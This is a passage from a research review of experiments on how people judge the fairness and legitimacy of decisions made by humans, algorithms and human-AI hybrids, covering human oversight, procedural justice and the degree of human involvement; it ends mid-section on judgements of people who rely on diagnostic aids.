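The gain in legitimacy from human oversight does not rise strictly with a decision's importance, since oversight helped more for police patrols than for health services. But when a program only notified citizens, people considered it less legitimate for important decisions than for decisions about potholes, and this difference was no longer significant when a human oversaw the program. A plausible reason is that people want someone to be able to step in when a mistake could keep a person in prison, while a mistake about which pothole to repair is less urgent.

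### When the decisions are often wrong

Errors lowered perceived legitimacy for both human officials and the program, but more for the officials. Each additional ten percentage points of error lowered the officials' rating by 14.84 points and the program's by 10.80. An increase from 10% to 50% would therefore lower the officials' rating by about 59 points and the program's by about 43. Waldman and Martin suggest that people may retain some general faith in technology even after it makes mistakes. The ratings measure the legitimacy of the decision, and people may judge differently when asked who deserves the blame.

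Oversight raised perceived legitimacy even when errors were common. Across all the descriptions, it added about 34 points compared with a program that had neither safeguard, roughly as much as cutting the error rate by 32 percentage points. On a straight-line estimate, people would rate an overseen program that was wrong 42% of the time about the same as an unsupervised one that was wrong 10% of the time.

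This is some evidence against the double-failure claim. Unlike the researchers in the hiring experiment, Waldman and Martin told participants outright that many decisions were incorrect. If the double-failure effect were strong, the overseen program should have looked worse to participants than the unsupervised one, but it looked much better.

However, the descriptions mentioned the overseer after the error rate, so some participants may have assumed that the organisation hired the overseer to fix the errors. Those participants would not have been judging a failure by both the program and the overseer. Waldman and Martin also report a single error penalty across all descriptions of the program, so their results do not show whether each extra error lowered ratings of the overseen program more than ratings of the others. A clearer test would state that the overseer had reviewed and approved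 the wrong decisions.

A single rating of legitimacy can also hide the problem that appeared in the budget experiment. The overseer in these descriptions is an unelected, hired professional, and residents have no more say over the potholes than before. Someone who thought oversight made the process safer but left citizens just as powerless could still give a higher rating. If Waldman and Martin had asked about input legitimacy separately, they might have found little or no gain.

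People also seem to value human oversight without knowing whether it improves decisions. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) similarly found, in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, that adding a human judge closed the gap in perceived fairness between human and algorithmic court decisions, even when the judge barely scrutinised the algorithm's recommendation. A public authority could therefore make its decisions look more legitimate by hiring an overseer who corrects nothing. Waldman and Martin warn against treating their results as an endorsement of human oversight, since they compared it only with notification and with no safeguard.

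## Procedural justice of human, automated and hybrid decisions

People are more likely to see an authority as legitimate if they think its procedures are fair. Experiments have had mixed results on how fair people think hybrid decisions are. In some, people considered a hybrid about as fair as a human decision-maker. In another, the hybrid scored roughly halfway between the human and the automated system, and in a 2026 experiment it scored below both.

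### What makes a procedure seem fair

Questionnaires on procedural justice draw mainly on two older theories. John Thibaut and Laurens Walker (1975) argued that people want some control over decisions that affect them. Gerald Leventhal (1980) set out standards that a decision-maker should meet, such as consistency and accuracy. *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Draws and colleagues, 2023) lists seven criteria from this research. The questions and likely effects in the table below are illustrations.

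| Criterion | What a rejected job applicant might ask | Likely effect of adding a person to an automated system |
|---|---|---|
| Voice | Could I explain my situation? | Helps if the person listens to applicants |
| Influence on the outcome | Could anything I said have changed the result? | Helps if the person can overrule the system |
| Consistency | Did everyone face the same rules? | May hurt, because people vary |
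| Lack of bias | Did prejudice play a part? | Could go either way |
| Accuracy | Did they use correct and relevant information? | Helps if the person notices what the system left out |
| Correctability | Can I get a mistake put right? | Helps if the person reviews complaints |
| Ethicality | Did the process meet moral standards? | Probably helps in unusual cases |

A hybrid can therefore gain on some criteria and lose on others. Yurrita and colleagues found signs of this when 267 people read about a bank refusing a fictional customer a loan. In some versions a system handled every application alone, and in others a bank employee checked the cases in which the system had low confidence. The employee made no detectable difference to procedural justice overall, although the experiment could easily have missed a small effect. Analysing the criteria separately suggested that the employee might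 make the process seem less consistent and more biased.

### Correcting errors or showing respect

Theories also differ on why people value a fair procedure. On an error-correction account, applicants want an appeal because it could reverse a wrong decision. On a relational account, they take a fair procedure as a sign that the authority respects them, so they value it even when it doesn't change the decision. Lind, Kanfer and Earley (1990) found that people judged a procedure fairer if they could state their views, even when it was too late to affect the decision.

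The buffering account is mainly about catching errors. But if people value human involvement as a sign of respect, they may consider a hybrid fair without expecting it to make fewer mistakes.

Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, tested the two accounts with 1,919 job seekers in the United States. Each person chose between two hiring systems eight times. The researchers randomly varied whether a human or the AI made the final decision, and the share of qualified applicants the system wrongly rejected (10%, 20% or 30%). They also varied four safeguards, including an independent bias audit and an appeal to a human.

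Job seekers were 27 percentage points more likely to choose a system if a human made the final decision. Cutting wrongful rejections from 30% to 10% had about the same effect (28.5 points). Offering an appeal raised the likelihood by 16 points, and a bias audit raised it by 7.

The value job seekers placed on an appeal hardly changed between error rates of 10% and 30%, and the data rule out a change of more than about three points. If people valued an appeal only for the mistakes it could reverse, it should have been worth about three times as much at the higher rate, or roughly 24 points compared with 8, given the average value of 16. Wang and colleagues caution that job seekers may have doubted that an appeal would work in a system that made so many mistakes.

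Human involvement did not become more valuable as errors increased either. It was worth 28.5 points at a 10% error rate, 28.9 at 20% and 23.9 at 30%. A person whose main job was to catch the AI's mistakes should be worth more when there are more of them, but the stated error rate was for the whole system and already accounted for any mistakes the person caught. Job seekers who took it literally must have preferred the human for reasons other than accuracy. Every system in the experiment used AI, so the results can't show whether people would have preferred a human working alone.

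### What fairness ratings can reveal about trust

People who can't observe an employer's motives may infer them from its procedures. Applying rules consistently suggests integrity, and listening to applicants suggests goodwill. Kares and colleagues call procedural justice "closely related to trust", citing a 2011 paper by Colquitt and Rodell. They use earlier findings on justice as indirect evidence of how people might trust a hybrid.

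The inference from fairness to trust is weaker for some criteria than for others. Accuracy and lack of bias correspond fairly well to ability and integrity, but voice and correctability give power to the applicant. They can reduce the need for trust, because an applicant who can appeal to an independent reviewer has less to lose from a bad decision. An employer could therefore make its hiring seem much fairer by adding an appeal, without making applicants trust its recruiters more.

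People may also take part in a process they doubt. The job seekers in the 2026 experiment rated the legitimacy of AI hiring at 2.85 out of 5 on average, but their intention to apply to employers that use it at 3.24. About 8% doubted its legitimacy and intended to apply anyway. The two ratings had a correlation of 0.65, so one accounted for about 42% of the variation in the other. If fairness and trust are linked about as closely, people will probably also trust a hybrid less than a human if it seems less fair, but the difference in trust could be much smaller than the difference in perceived fairness.

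### Simple and complex decisions about public employees

Nagtegaal (2021), in *The impact of using algorithms for managerial decisions*, ran two experiments on how public employees judge decisions about themselves, one with 109 participants in the Netherlands and one with 126 in the UK. A manager, an algorithm or both together made the decisions, which were either low or high in complexity.

Université Laval's *La perception des agents publics au sujet de la justice procédurale*, a summary of the research, gives setting an employee's daily expense allowance as an example of a simple decision and assessing an employee's performance as one of a complex decision. Assessing performance is complex because it can involve qualities that are hard to measure, such as compassion or creativity.

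Employees considered an algorithm fairer than a manager for simple decisions, because they saw managers as subjective and biased. For complex decisions they preferred a manager, with or without an algorithm, to an algorithm alone. They thought a manager could use emotional intelligence.

Later researchers have described the hybrid's results in different ways. Kares and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that people can see a hybrid as less fair than a single decision-maker. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2023), in *Fair Governance With Humans and Machines*, report that the hybrid was in the middle and did not differ significantly from the human. Yurrita and colleagues cite the paper as finding that hybrids can increase procedural justice. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021), a review, reports that hybrids seemed the fairest option in highly complex situations.

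Most of these descriptions are compatible, because researchers can describe a hybrid that scores between a manager and an algorithm as less fair than one or fairer than the other. But that hybrid can't also be the fairest of the three. Nagtegaal supports the more favourable reading, concluding in the abstract that adding an algorithm to a manager's decision-making "can increase procedural justice for high complexity practices". Université Laval instead reports that hybrids increased procedural justice for simple decisions and did not reduce it for complex ones.

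Kares and colleagues' use of the paper has the least support. They cite it when discussing hiring, which they consider complex, but neither the abstract nor the other descriptions report that the hybrid scored significantly lower than a manager on complex decisions. Their reading could still be right for simple decisions, where a hybrid rated between the manager and the algorithm would score below the algorithm.

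The two experiments may also have given different results because each Dutch participant saw only one arrangement, applied to one simple and one complex decision, while the British participants saw all the arrangements. If the Dutch participants were evenly divided among three arrangements, each group had about 36 people. The experiment would then have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups only if the true difference was at least about two-thirds of a standard deviation.

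The British experiment could detect smaller differences because each person rated every arrangement. If people's ratings of two arrangements had a correlation of 0.5, it could detect a difference of a quarter of a standard deviation. It could therefore have found a modest advantage for the hybrid that the Dutch experiment missed. Seeing the arrangements together may also have made participants notice a difference they would otherwise have ignored.

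### When people prefer the algorithm

Employees rated the algorithm above the manager for simple decisions, so these decisions can distinguish between the buffering and tool explanations, which the shortlist experiments could not do. Buffering predicts that employees will rate the hybrid at least as high as the algorithm, while the tool explanation predicts that they will rate it the same as the manager.

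A hybrid score between the manager's and the algorithm's fits neither prediction exactly and looks more like an average of the two. If the hybrid really increased procedural justice compared with the manager, as the Laval summary suggests, the tool explanation is wrong for these decisions. But if the difference was not significant, as Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's description suggests, the tool explanation could still be right. The evidence against full buffering has the same weakness, since the hybrid's true score could be closer to the algorithm's than its measured average suggests.

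The division of work between manager and algorithm makes the test harder to interpret. The Laval summary describes a manager who confirms the algorithm's decision, so employees may have thought the algorithm was in charge and rated the hybrid accordingly.

Employees may also give more weight to whichever member suits the task, such as the algorithm for decisions about expenses and the manager for decisions about performance. The hybrid would then score close to its better member on both tasks, as buffering predicts, even if employees did not expect the manager and the algorithm to catch each other's mistakes.

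University admissions and red-light enforcement could provide a better test. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach cite a survey in which students considered admissions fairer and less biased when an algorithm, rather than a committee, made the decisions. Researchers could ask students about a committee that consults the algorithm but makes its own decisions. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach also cite a study in which Black participants preferred red-light cameras to police officers after seeing a picture that suggested their local force employed few Black officers. Testing a hybrid of cameras and officers would show whether a trusted machine can make up for specific doubts about human bias.

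### Familiarity with AI in hiring

*Allying with AI?* (Gonzalez et al., 2022) compared human, AI and hybrid decision-making in two hiring experiments, one with undergraduates and one with online panel members. In the first experiment, a human, an AI or both together managed either the initial screening or the final stage of selection. Participants generally reacted better to the human and the hybrid than to the AI alone. Kares and colleagues describe the hybrid as comparable to the human in procedural justice.

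Adding a human reduced negative reactions mainly among people who knew little about AI. In the second experiment, in which the employer used interview recordings to select hotel managers, reactions to the hybrid also generally depended on familiarity with AI.

This could mean that people unfamiliar with AI rely on the human to make up for their doubts about it, or that people who know AI well have fewer doubts. For example, if everyone rated the hybrid 4 out of 5, but unfamiliar people rated AI alone 3 and familiar people rated it 4, adding a human would raise the rating by one point only among unfamiliar people.

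The tool explanation would fit that example well, because the hybrid's score doesn't depend on what people think of AI. It would fit badly if people more familiar with AI also rated the hybrid differently but gave the human working alone the same score, because they would then be judging the AI's contribution as well as the person using it. Researchers can't distinguish between these possibilities if they look only at the gap between the hybrid's score and the AI's.

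### Choosing employees for a career programme

Köchling, Wehner and Ruhle (2024), in *This (AI)n't fair?*, found a penalty for the hybrid even though humans made the final decision. They asked 280 working adults in Germany to imagine that their employer was selecting people for a career development programme. In the human version, a committee of managers decided. In the hybrid version, an AI evaluated employee data, and the committee used its evaluation to decide. In the automated version, the AI decided alone. Each participant read about one version.

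The table gives standardised effects, which allow comparisons between ratings on different scales. Negative numbers mean lower ratings than for the committee alone.

| Rating | Committee with AI | AI alone | Hybrid's effect as a share of the AI's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | −0.136 | −0.273 | 50% |
| Satisfaction with the process | −0.132 | −0.320 | 41% |
| Intrusion on privacy | +0.200 | +0.277 | 72% |

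By a rough conversion, the hybrid scored about 0.3 standard deviations below the committee on fairness, and the AI scored about 0.6 below. The hybrid's score was therefore about the average of the other two.

Neither buffering nor the tool explanation fits, because both predict that the hybrid will score at least as high as the committee alone. Mild compounding is still possible. Köchling and colleagues expected a penalty partly because the evaluators might rely heavily on the AI's ranking, consciously or not. They cite earlier research in which HR managers used an algorithm's recommendation to defend decisions that employees questioned.

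Human involvement did least to relieve concerns about privacy. The AI has already analysed the employee's data by the time the committee meets, and the committee's own decision can't undo that. In the EU budget experiment, adding politicians also restored only part of the influence that citizens thought they had lost to an AI.

Some of the fairness penalty may have come from the data instead of the AI. In one human-only version, the committee used no records, but every version with an AI used records such as absences and overtime. Some versions also used information from social media, which lowered perceived fairness more than adding an AI to the committee did. People objected to social media data about equally whoever made the decision.

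In both the hybrid and automated versions, people who considered the process less fair also found the company less attractive and were more inclined to leave. To test whether fairness caused these reactions, Köchling and colleagues ran another experiment in which they described the process to 157 working adults as either fair or unfair. People who read that it was unfair liked the company less and were more likely to think about leaving. Participants only imagined how they would react, but the results suggest that lower perceived fairness can make people less willing to depend on an employer.

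### A hybrid rated below both its members

*Procedural Justice and The Limits Of Explanations In Human-AI Decision-Making* (Merz, Shollo and Hopf, 2026) reports an online experiment on ethically sensitive decisions with 224 participants. From the position of the people receiving the decisions, the hybrid scored lower on procedural justice than either a human or an AI deciding alone.

No average of the human and automated ratings can produce this result, so people must have rated the hybrid lower because it combines the two. Buffering and the tool explanation can't account for it either.

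The gap was probably large enough to matter. If each participant judged one arrangement and the groups were equal in size, about 75 people rated each. A difference between two arrangements would have to be at least about a third of a standard deviation to be statistically significant. But small experiments tend to overestimate the effects they detect, so the true gap could be smaller.

Explanations raised procedural justice somewhat in all three arrangements, but the hybrid still received lower ratings. An applicant may learn from an explanation that she lacked experience and still not know whether a person reached that conclusion or just accepted it from a machine. In the loan experiment by Yurrita and colleagues, explanations improved informational fairness, which concerns whether people receive enough information about a decision, while the right to contest the decision improved procedural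 justice.

Perceived benevolence accounted for much of the difference between the arrangements. People saw less goodwill in the hybrid than in the AI, although an AI presumably has none. Perhaps people don't feel slighted by a machine because they don't expect personal attention from it, whereas a person who could have considered the case but left part of it to a machine may seem not to care. Riedl and colleagues offered a similar explanation for the low trust in psychiatrists who use AI.

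The result therefore matches the strongest prediction of the error-compounding account, but perhaps not because people expect worse decisions. Someone who sees a lack of goodwill could rate a hybrid as unfair even if they expect its decisions to be more accurate.

Merz and colleagues introduce the term "Hybrid Dysphoria" for the discomfort people feel when the roles in a human-AI collaboration are ambiguous. If a hospital committee refuses a patient an expensive treatment after consulting an AI, the patient may not know whether the committee considered the case carefully with the help of the AI's analysis or approved the AI's recommendation without much thought. The patient then doesn't know whom to persuade or hold responsible. A decision by a committee alone or an AI alone may be just as unwelcome, but the patient knows who made it.

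Ambiguity is a plausible cause, but the role of benevolence is only indirect evidence for it. People could see a hybrid as less benevolent even if they knew exactly who decided. People who dislike a process for some other reason may also rate it low on both benevolence and fairness, so the two ratings could be correlated without one causing the other.

Researchers could test directly whether ambiguity causes the discomfort by describing the same hybrid in two ways. One group would read only that a person and an AI decided together, while another would read exactly what the AI contributed and who made the final decision. If ambiguity is the cause, the clearer description should remove most of the penalty. But if people object to using a machine for moral judgements, the added detail could make them like the hybrid even less.

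### Why the studies disagree

The table shows where the hybrid scored in each study. Nagtegaal's results appear separately for simple and complex decisions.

| Study | Decision | Hybrid compared with human | Hybrid compared with system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nagtegaal, simple | Such as expense allowances | Level or higher | Probably lower |
| Nagtegaal, complex | Such as performance assessment | Level or higher | Higher |
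| Gonzalez and colleagues | Hiring | About level | Generally higher |
| Köchling and colleagues | Career programme | Lower | Higher |
| Yurrita and colleagues | Loan application | Not tested | No clear difference |
| Wang and colleagues | Hiring | Not tested | Higher |
| Merz and colleagues | Ethically sensitive decisions | Lower | Lower |

The type of decision probably explains part of the disagreement. Public employees preferred an algorithm for simple decisions and a manager for complex ones, so people can rate the same hybrid better or worse depending on the task. Goodwill may also matter more when a decision is ethically sensitive than when it is about expenses. But ethical sensitivity alone can't explain why the hybrid scored below the AI in the experiment by Merz and colleagues, since it should also make people reluctant to let an AI decide by itself.

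The human's role also differed. In the loan experiment, the bank employee saw only the cases in which the system was unsure, whereas in the career experiment, the committee made every final decision. This may be why adding the committee improved on the system alone and adding the bank employee did not. It doesn't explain why the committee seemed less fair with an AI than without one, or why Gonzalez and colleagues found no similar penalty in hiring.

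The studies also differ in whether people rated one arrangement or chose between several. If everyone considers human decisions very slightly fairer, they will all choose a system with a human over an otherwise identical one without, and the preference will look overwhelming. If each person instead rates only one system on a seven-point scale, the averages will be almost the same. This could help explain why human involvement made a large difference to the job seekers' choices but none that Yurrita and colleagues could detect. The job seekers also rated how acceptable each system was, and those ratings put the features in a similar order, so the preference seems real even if the choices exaggerated its strength.

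The job seekers imagined a system evaluating them, while participants in the loan experiment judged how the bank treated Kim. Wang and colleagues cite research showing that people subject to a decision react differently from observers. Everyone in the loan experiment also knew that the bank had refused the application. Earlier research found that procedural justice matters most to people who receive bad outcomes, so a process that seems acceptable before a decision may seem worse to someone who has just been rejected.

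Chance may explain the difference between the hiring and career experiments. In the career experiment, the rough 95% interval for the hybrid's fairness penalty relative to a human runs from 0.08 to 0.52 standard deviations. A true penalty of 0.2 would fit that result and could easily go undetected in another experiment of similar size. The result of Merz and colleagues is harder to explain by chance, because their hybrid scored below the AI, whereas the hybrid scored above the AI in the hiring and career experiments and for complex decisions about public employees.

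## How the degree of human control changes perceived fairness

How fair people consider a hybrid procedure seems to depend on how much the human does. The human may examine every case or nearly always accept the system's recommendation. In one experiment, participants considered a procedure with a lightly involved human about as fair as a human deciding alone, and a procedure in which the human analysed every case fairer still. In two other experiments, human supervision made no detectable difference to perceived fairness compared with full automation, possibly because the supervisors had less authority or less to do.

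### Four ways to share a public decision

Hermstrüwer and Langenbach asked 1,598 Americans from the online work platform Mechanical Turk to judge three kinds of public decision: police deciding whether to search everyone in a small area for weapons, a school admitting applicants who are likely to graduate, and an immigration authority sending refugees to places where they are likely to find work. Each participant read about all three decisions under only one of four procedures.

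- **Human alone:** An official analyses the case and decides.
- **High human involvement:** An algorithm analyses the case and presents its assessment to the official, who also analyses every case before deciding.
- **Low human involvement:** The algorithm does the same, but the official usually relies on its assessment and analyses only some cases. The official can still decide differently.
- **Machine alone:** The algorithm decides, and the official cannot override it.

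Participants rated how fair the procedure was and how accurate they expected its predictions to be, both from 1 to 7.

| Procedure | Fairness | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| High human involvement | 5.20 | 5.20 |
| Human alone | 4.89 | 4.90 |
| Low human involvement | 4.84 | 5.01 |
| Machine alone | 4.64 | 4.83 |

High human involvement scored significantly higher on fairness than the other three procedures, and the machine alone scored significantly lower than the rest. Low involvement and the human alone did not differ significantly, although the margin of error is roughly 0.2 points. Adding a human who did little work therefore closed most of the gap between the machine alone and the human alone. Having the human analyse every case added another 0.36 points.

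The high-involvement hybrid scored higher than either the human or the automated system alone, as strong buffering predicts. But it was also the only procedure in which every case received two full analyses. People may prefer two opinions to one, in which case two officials who each analysed every case might have scored just as well.

The effects are small. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach report an effect size (*r*) of 0.044 between low human involvement and the machine alone, and 0.155 between high involvement and the machine alone. Researchers usually call an *r* of 0.1 small and 0.3 medium. Even at 0.155, a randomly chosen rating of the high-involvement procedure would be higher than a randomly chosen rating of the machine only about 59% of the time, counting ties as half. Ratings also fell by 0.27 points between the first and third descriptions participants read, slightly more than the gap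 between human and machine.

The differences may be small partly because humans did some of the work in every procedure. Even when the machine decided alone, school officials interviewed the applicant and a case manager interviewed the refugee. The procedures in those two settings therefore differed only in who analysed the information and made the decision. A system with no human contact might have scored lower.

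### How much of the preference is about accuracy

Hermstrüwer and Langenbach used a mediation analysis to estimate how much of each difference in fairness came from beliefs about accuracy. The analysis splits the effect of a procedure into two parts:

total effect = direct effect + (effect on expected accuracy × effect of expected accuracy on fairness).

As an illustration, if each extra point of expected accuracy raised perceived fairness by 0.7 points, the average ratings would divide as follows, with the human alone as the comparison.

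| Procedure | Difference in fairness | Part due to accuracy | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| High human involvement | +0.31 | +0.21 | +0.10 |
| Low human involvement | −0.05 | +0.08 | −0.13 |
| Machine alone | −0.25 | −0.05 | −0.20 |

The published results show the same pattern. Participants thought high human involvement was fairer than the human alone, and expected accuracy explained a considerable part of that difference. The remainder narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.063). Participants expected the machine alone to be about as accurate as the human but still thought it less fair, and this difference hardly changed when the analysis held expected accuracy constant.

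When the analysis held accuracy constant, low human involvement scored slightly below the human alone, though this difference also narrowly missed significance (p = 0.067). People may see a lightly supervised algorithm as reasonably accurate and still feel that the official should have looked at the case.

These ratings also help show whether people believe in the double check that the buffering account requires. Participants expected the high-involvement pair to be significantly more accurate than either a human or a machine alone. This contradicts the idea that people generally expect a human and a system to make each other's work worse, at least when both analyse every case.

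However, the analysis can't establish that beliefs about accuracy caused the fairness ratings. Participants answered the fairness question first, so someone who called a procedure fair may have rated its accuracy higher to be consistent. The hiring experiment by Wang and colleagues avoids this problem because the researchers set the error rate. Job seekers in that experiment still valued human involvement highly, which supports the conclusion that accuracy is only part of the reason.

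### Policing, school admissions and refugee placement

High involvement scored highest in all three settings, but the value of the human varied.

| Setting | Human alone | High involvement | Low involvement | Machine alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policing | 4.51 | 5.02 | 4.74 | 4.50 |
| School admissions | 5.15 | 5.29 | 4.86 | 4.70 |
| Refugee placement | 5.00 | 5.29 | 4.94 | 4.71 |

In policing, participants considered an officer no fairer than an algorithm, but rated the two together about half a point higher than either alone. Averaging the two ratings would not produce that result, and neither would seeing the algorithm as the officer's tool, so people must have seen some benefit in the combination. They may have expected the algorithm to restrain a prejudiced officer, or wanted a second analysis before the police searched anyone.

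Hermstrüwer and Langenbach suggest that the officer's low score reflects a loss of trust in the police after repeated abuses, including the murder of George Floyd in 2020. If so, the hybrid compensated for distrust of the human, which is harder to find examples of than a hybrid compensating for distrust of the machine.

The effect of human involvement was clearer in school admissions. People rated the admissions board about as fair with an algorithm as without one if the board analysed every application. When the board usually relied on the algorithm, its rating was significantly lower, by 0.29 points, than when it decided alone. The board may also have been rated well because it was a group, whereas a single official decided in the other two settings.

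For refugee placement, high human involvement again scored significantly above the other procedures. Low involvement did not differ significantly from the human or the machine alone, so a small human role did not clearly improve perceived fairness there. The pooled advantage of low involvement over the machine (0.20 points) was significant only because combining the three settings provided more data.

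### When supervision made no detectable difference

In *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Wang, Harper and Zhu (2020) told workers on Mechanical Turk that the platform was testing an algorithm for awarding its "Master" qualification, which gives access to exclusive and often better-paid tasks. Each worker entered their ID and was told they had passed or failed. The result was random, which the researchers explained afterwards.

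Some participants read that the algorithm made the final decision, while others read that the platform's staff considered the algorithm's decision case by case. Across 579 responses, the staff's involvement raised perceived fairness by 0.09 points on a seven-point scale, which was not significant. Receiving a failing decision lowered it by about 1.04 points.

The result is partly consistent with Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's experiment on public decisions. Its 95% interval, −0.13 to 0.31, includes the 0.20-point gain they found for low human involvement but not the 0.56-point gain for high involvement. Staff who consider each decision may therefore reassure people a little, but seemingly less than an official who analyses each case independently.

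The published estimates also hint that human review can reduce perceived fairness among people who fail. Staff involvement raised fairness by about 0.31 points among people who passed and lowered it by about 0.11 among those who failed. The difference between these effects narrowly missed significance, so it could be due to chance. But the pattern would make sense if people who fail can dismiss an algorithm's judgement more easily than one that staff have confirmed.

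In the loan experiment by Yurrita and colleagues, a bank employee checked only the cases in which an algorithm had low confidence. In a Bayesian analysis, the data were about seven times as likely if this supervision had no effect on procedural justice as under the alternative hypothesis the researchers tested. The experiment could still have missed a true effect of up to about a quarter of a standard deviation.

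In their comments, 75 of the 267 participants asked for a greater human role, such as having a person handle borderline cases or talk to the applicant. They did so whether or not their version already included the employee. Thirteen said that a human should always make the final decision.

Yurrita and colleagues suggest that people may classify a decision-maker as either "a human" or "not a human". If an algorithm makes the initial decision and an employee checks only some cases, people may classify the whole arrangement as "not a human". Because the employee saw only some applications, participants may also have doubted whether anyone looked at the refused one.

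### Finding illegal holiday rentals

Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) gave the human a larger role in *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*. They based their research on a system that Amsterdam had designed, but not put into use, for investigating reports of illegal holiday rentals.

In initial interviews with 21 people who rent out property to tourists, many liked the idea of an AI that screens reports, but eight said civil servants could correct its errors. One pointed out that an official database might be out of date and miss an old licence, so "there has to be someone checking". Others wanted an official who could understand an owner's circumstances and listen to a defence. Only three were interested in whether humans had helped develop the system, so the interviewees were mostly thinking about people who deal with actual cases.

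In the experiment that followed, 223 participants each read about one of two arrangements. In the automated version, the AI assessed a reported property, and its assessment determined whether the owner received a warning letter. In the hybrid version, a civil servant evaluated the AI's assessment and used their own judgement to decide whether to send the letter.

Participants rated the hybrid as more able and more benevolent and, in an exploratory analysis, as having more integrity. The choice of arrangement had large effects, accounting for about 32% of the variation in perceived ability, 24% in integrity and 18% in benevolence. The hybrid also scored about 1.25 points higher on fairness, more than twice the gain from high human involvement in the experiment on public decisions.

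Perceived ability and integrity appeared to account for the gain in fairness. Perceived benevolence did not predict fairness once the analysis included the other two. In the experiment on ethically sensitive decisions, by contrast, people saw little goodwill in the hybrid and also thought it unfair. On a scale from −3 to 3, the average benevolence score was higher with a civil servant in charge (−0.49) than for the AI alone (−1.68), but it was still negative.

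The method may have enlarged the effects. Participants saw a diagram and an example of the process, which made the human's role obvious. They then answered 17 questions about the decision-maker's ability, benevolence and integrity before rating fairness. Someone who has just considered whether an AI cares about property owners may judge it more harshly than someone who hasn't.

The experiment did not test a civil servant working alone, so it can't show whether the hybrid seemed as fair as a human. If, for example, the AI scored 3 out of 7 on fairness and the hybrid 4.25, a civil servant alone might have scored 5.5, which would make the hybrid an even average of the two. A civil servant's score of 4.25 would fit buffering or the tool explanation, and a score of 3.8 would mean the hybrid seemed fairer than either alone. The results rule out a hybrid that scores below the AI, but they are compatible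 with any of these explanations.

### Advising and supervising

Yurrita and colleagues suggest that their results may have been more favourable to hybrids than earlier results because they used what they call an advisory arrangement, in which the civil servant received advice and then decided. In a supervisory arrangement, such as the one in the loan experiment, the system decides and the human can intervene.

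These labels describe who has authority, but not how much work the human does. An official who receives advice may follow it without reading the file, and a supervisor may study every case. The table lists authority and work separately and shows how much fairer each hybrid was rated than the automated system, in approximate standard deviations.

| Who makes the decision | Human examines every case | Human examines some cases |
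|---|---|---|
| Human, with advice from the system | 0.36 (public decisions, high involvement) | 0.13 (public decisions, low involvement) |
| System, under human supervision | 0.06 (online workers, not significant) | About 0 (loans, not significant) |

The rental experiment, with its gain of 1.25 points, also belongs in the top left cell. A human seems to add most to perceived fairness when they both make the decision and examine every case. The power to overrule the algorithm does not seem to be enough on its own, because officials in the low-involvement procedure always had it and still added little. Examining every case may also not be enough if the system has already decided.

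The lower left cell is the least certain. Participants in the qualification experiment read only that staff "considered" each decision, not whether the staff did their own analysis or could change the result. Yurrita and colleagues call this arrangement supervisory, but participants could have imagined staff who treated the algorithm's output as advice. Even researchers can find the labels hard to apply. In the same paper, Yurrita and colleagues describe the hybrid in Nagtegaal's research on public employees as advisory and later group it with mainly supervisory arrangements.

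The experiments also differ in ways that could produce the same pattern even if the human's role had no effect. The two that found a clear gain measured fairness with a single question, while the two that didn't averaged the answers to six or seven. The average in the loan experiment included qualities that a human might worsen, such as consistency, so it could hide a gain in overall fairness.

Knowing the outcome may also matter. Participants in the experiment on public decisions never learned what happened to anyone, whereas in the loan experiment the bank had refused the application. If human review helps mainly when people get what they want, a supervisor would seem less useful in the loan experiment than in one about approved loans.

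The 2026 hiring experiment is a better test of one part of the distinction, because the same job seekers chose between two roles for the human. The human either made the decision after the AI gave suggestions, or chose among the applicants who passed the AI's screening. With screening, a human may never review an applicant the AI rejects, unless the employer offers an appeal.

Job seekers nevertheless valued the two forms of human control almost equally. Compared with an AI that decided alone, AI suggestions followed by a human decision made them 28.7 percentage points more likely to choose a system, and AI screening followed by a human decision made them 25.7 points more likely. The difference was statistically significant, but screening kept about 90% of the benefit even though it gave the human less control. Perhaps job seekers saw the words "human decides" and did not think about the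 applicants the AI would reject before a human saw them.

That could also explain why the low-involvement officials did comparatively badly in school admissions, since their description stated openly that the decision would "usually be based on the computer algorithm alone". An employer or public authority that mentions only the human's final decision may gain most of the perceived fairness of human control while providing little actual control. The research on court decisions, in which a judge's minimal scrutiny closed the fairness gap, is consistent with this.

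In the high-involvement procedure, officials analyse every case just as they would without an algorithm, so the algorithm saves them no work. Low involvement saves work, and people considered it about as fair as a human deciding alone. Speed also matters to the people waiting for a decision. In the loan experiment, 47 participants named speed as an advantage of leaving humans out, and Yurrita and colleagues cite research by Lyons and colleagues in which people cared more about the type and speed of an appeal than about who reviewed it. None of the experiments on degrees of human control told participants how much longer the human's work would take, so an applicant who prefers a board that reads every file might change their mind if it meant waiting another month.

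## How people judge a person who relies on a machine

Patients may trust a doctor less for consulting a diagnostic program, even if the program works well, because they take its use as a sign that the doctor lacks skill or wants to save effort. Experiments in medicine and office work mostly find such a penalty, usually small or moderate. When a person and a machine both make a mistake, people tend to blame the person more, though the difference was very small in the largest and most representative sample.

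### What using an aid suggests about a person

This explanation for lower trust assumes that people judge someone's ability and effort partly by how that person works, and that they take reliance on an aid as evidence that the person was unable to do the task alone or unwilling to make the effort. It also assumes that their trust in the person and machine together depends on their opinion of the person. Unlike the error-compounding argument, it does not require people to expect worse decisions.

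The opposite view is that using a system well is a skill. A radiologist has to know when to follow a program's reading and when to overrule it, and a doctor who uses the best available equipment may look conscientious. Schilke and Reimann (2026) acknowledge in *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* that observers can see AI use as either added capability or overreliance. Observers may also be unsure whether to credit the person or the tool for good work.

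Which view is reasonable depends on who uses aids. Suppose half of a hospital's doctors are excellent diagnosticians, and that 30% of the excellent doctors use a program compared with 60% of the others. The probability that a doctor who uses it is excellent is then

(0.50 × 0.30) / (0.50 × 0.30 + 0.50 × 0.60) ≈ 33%.

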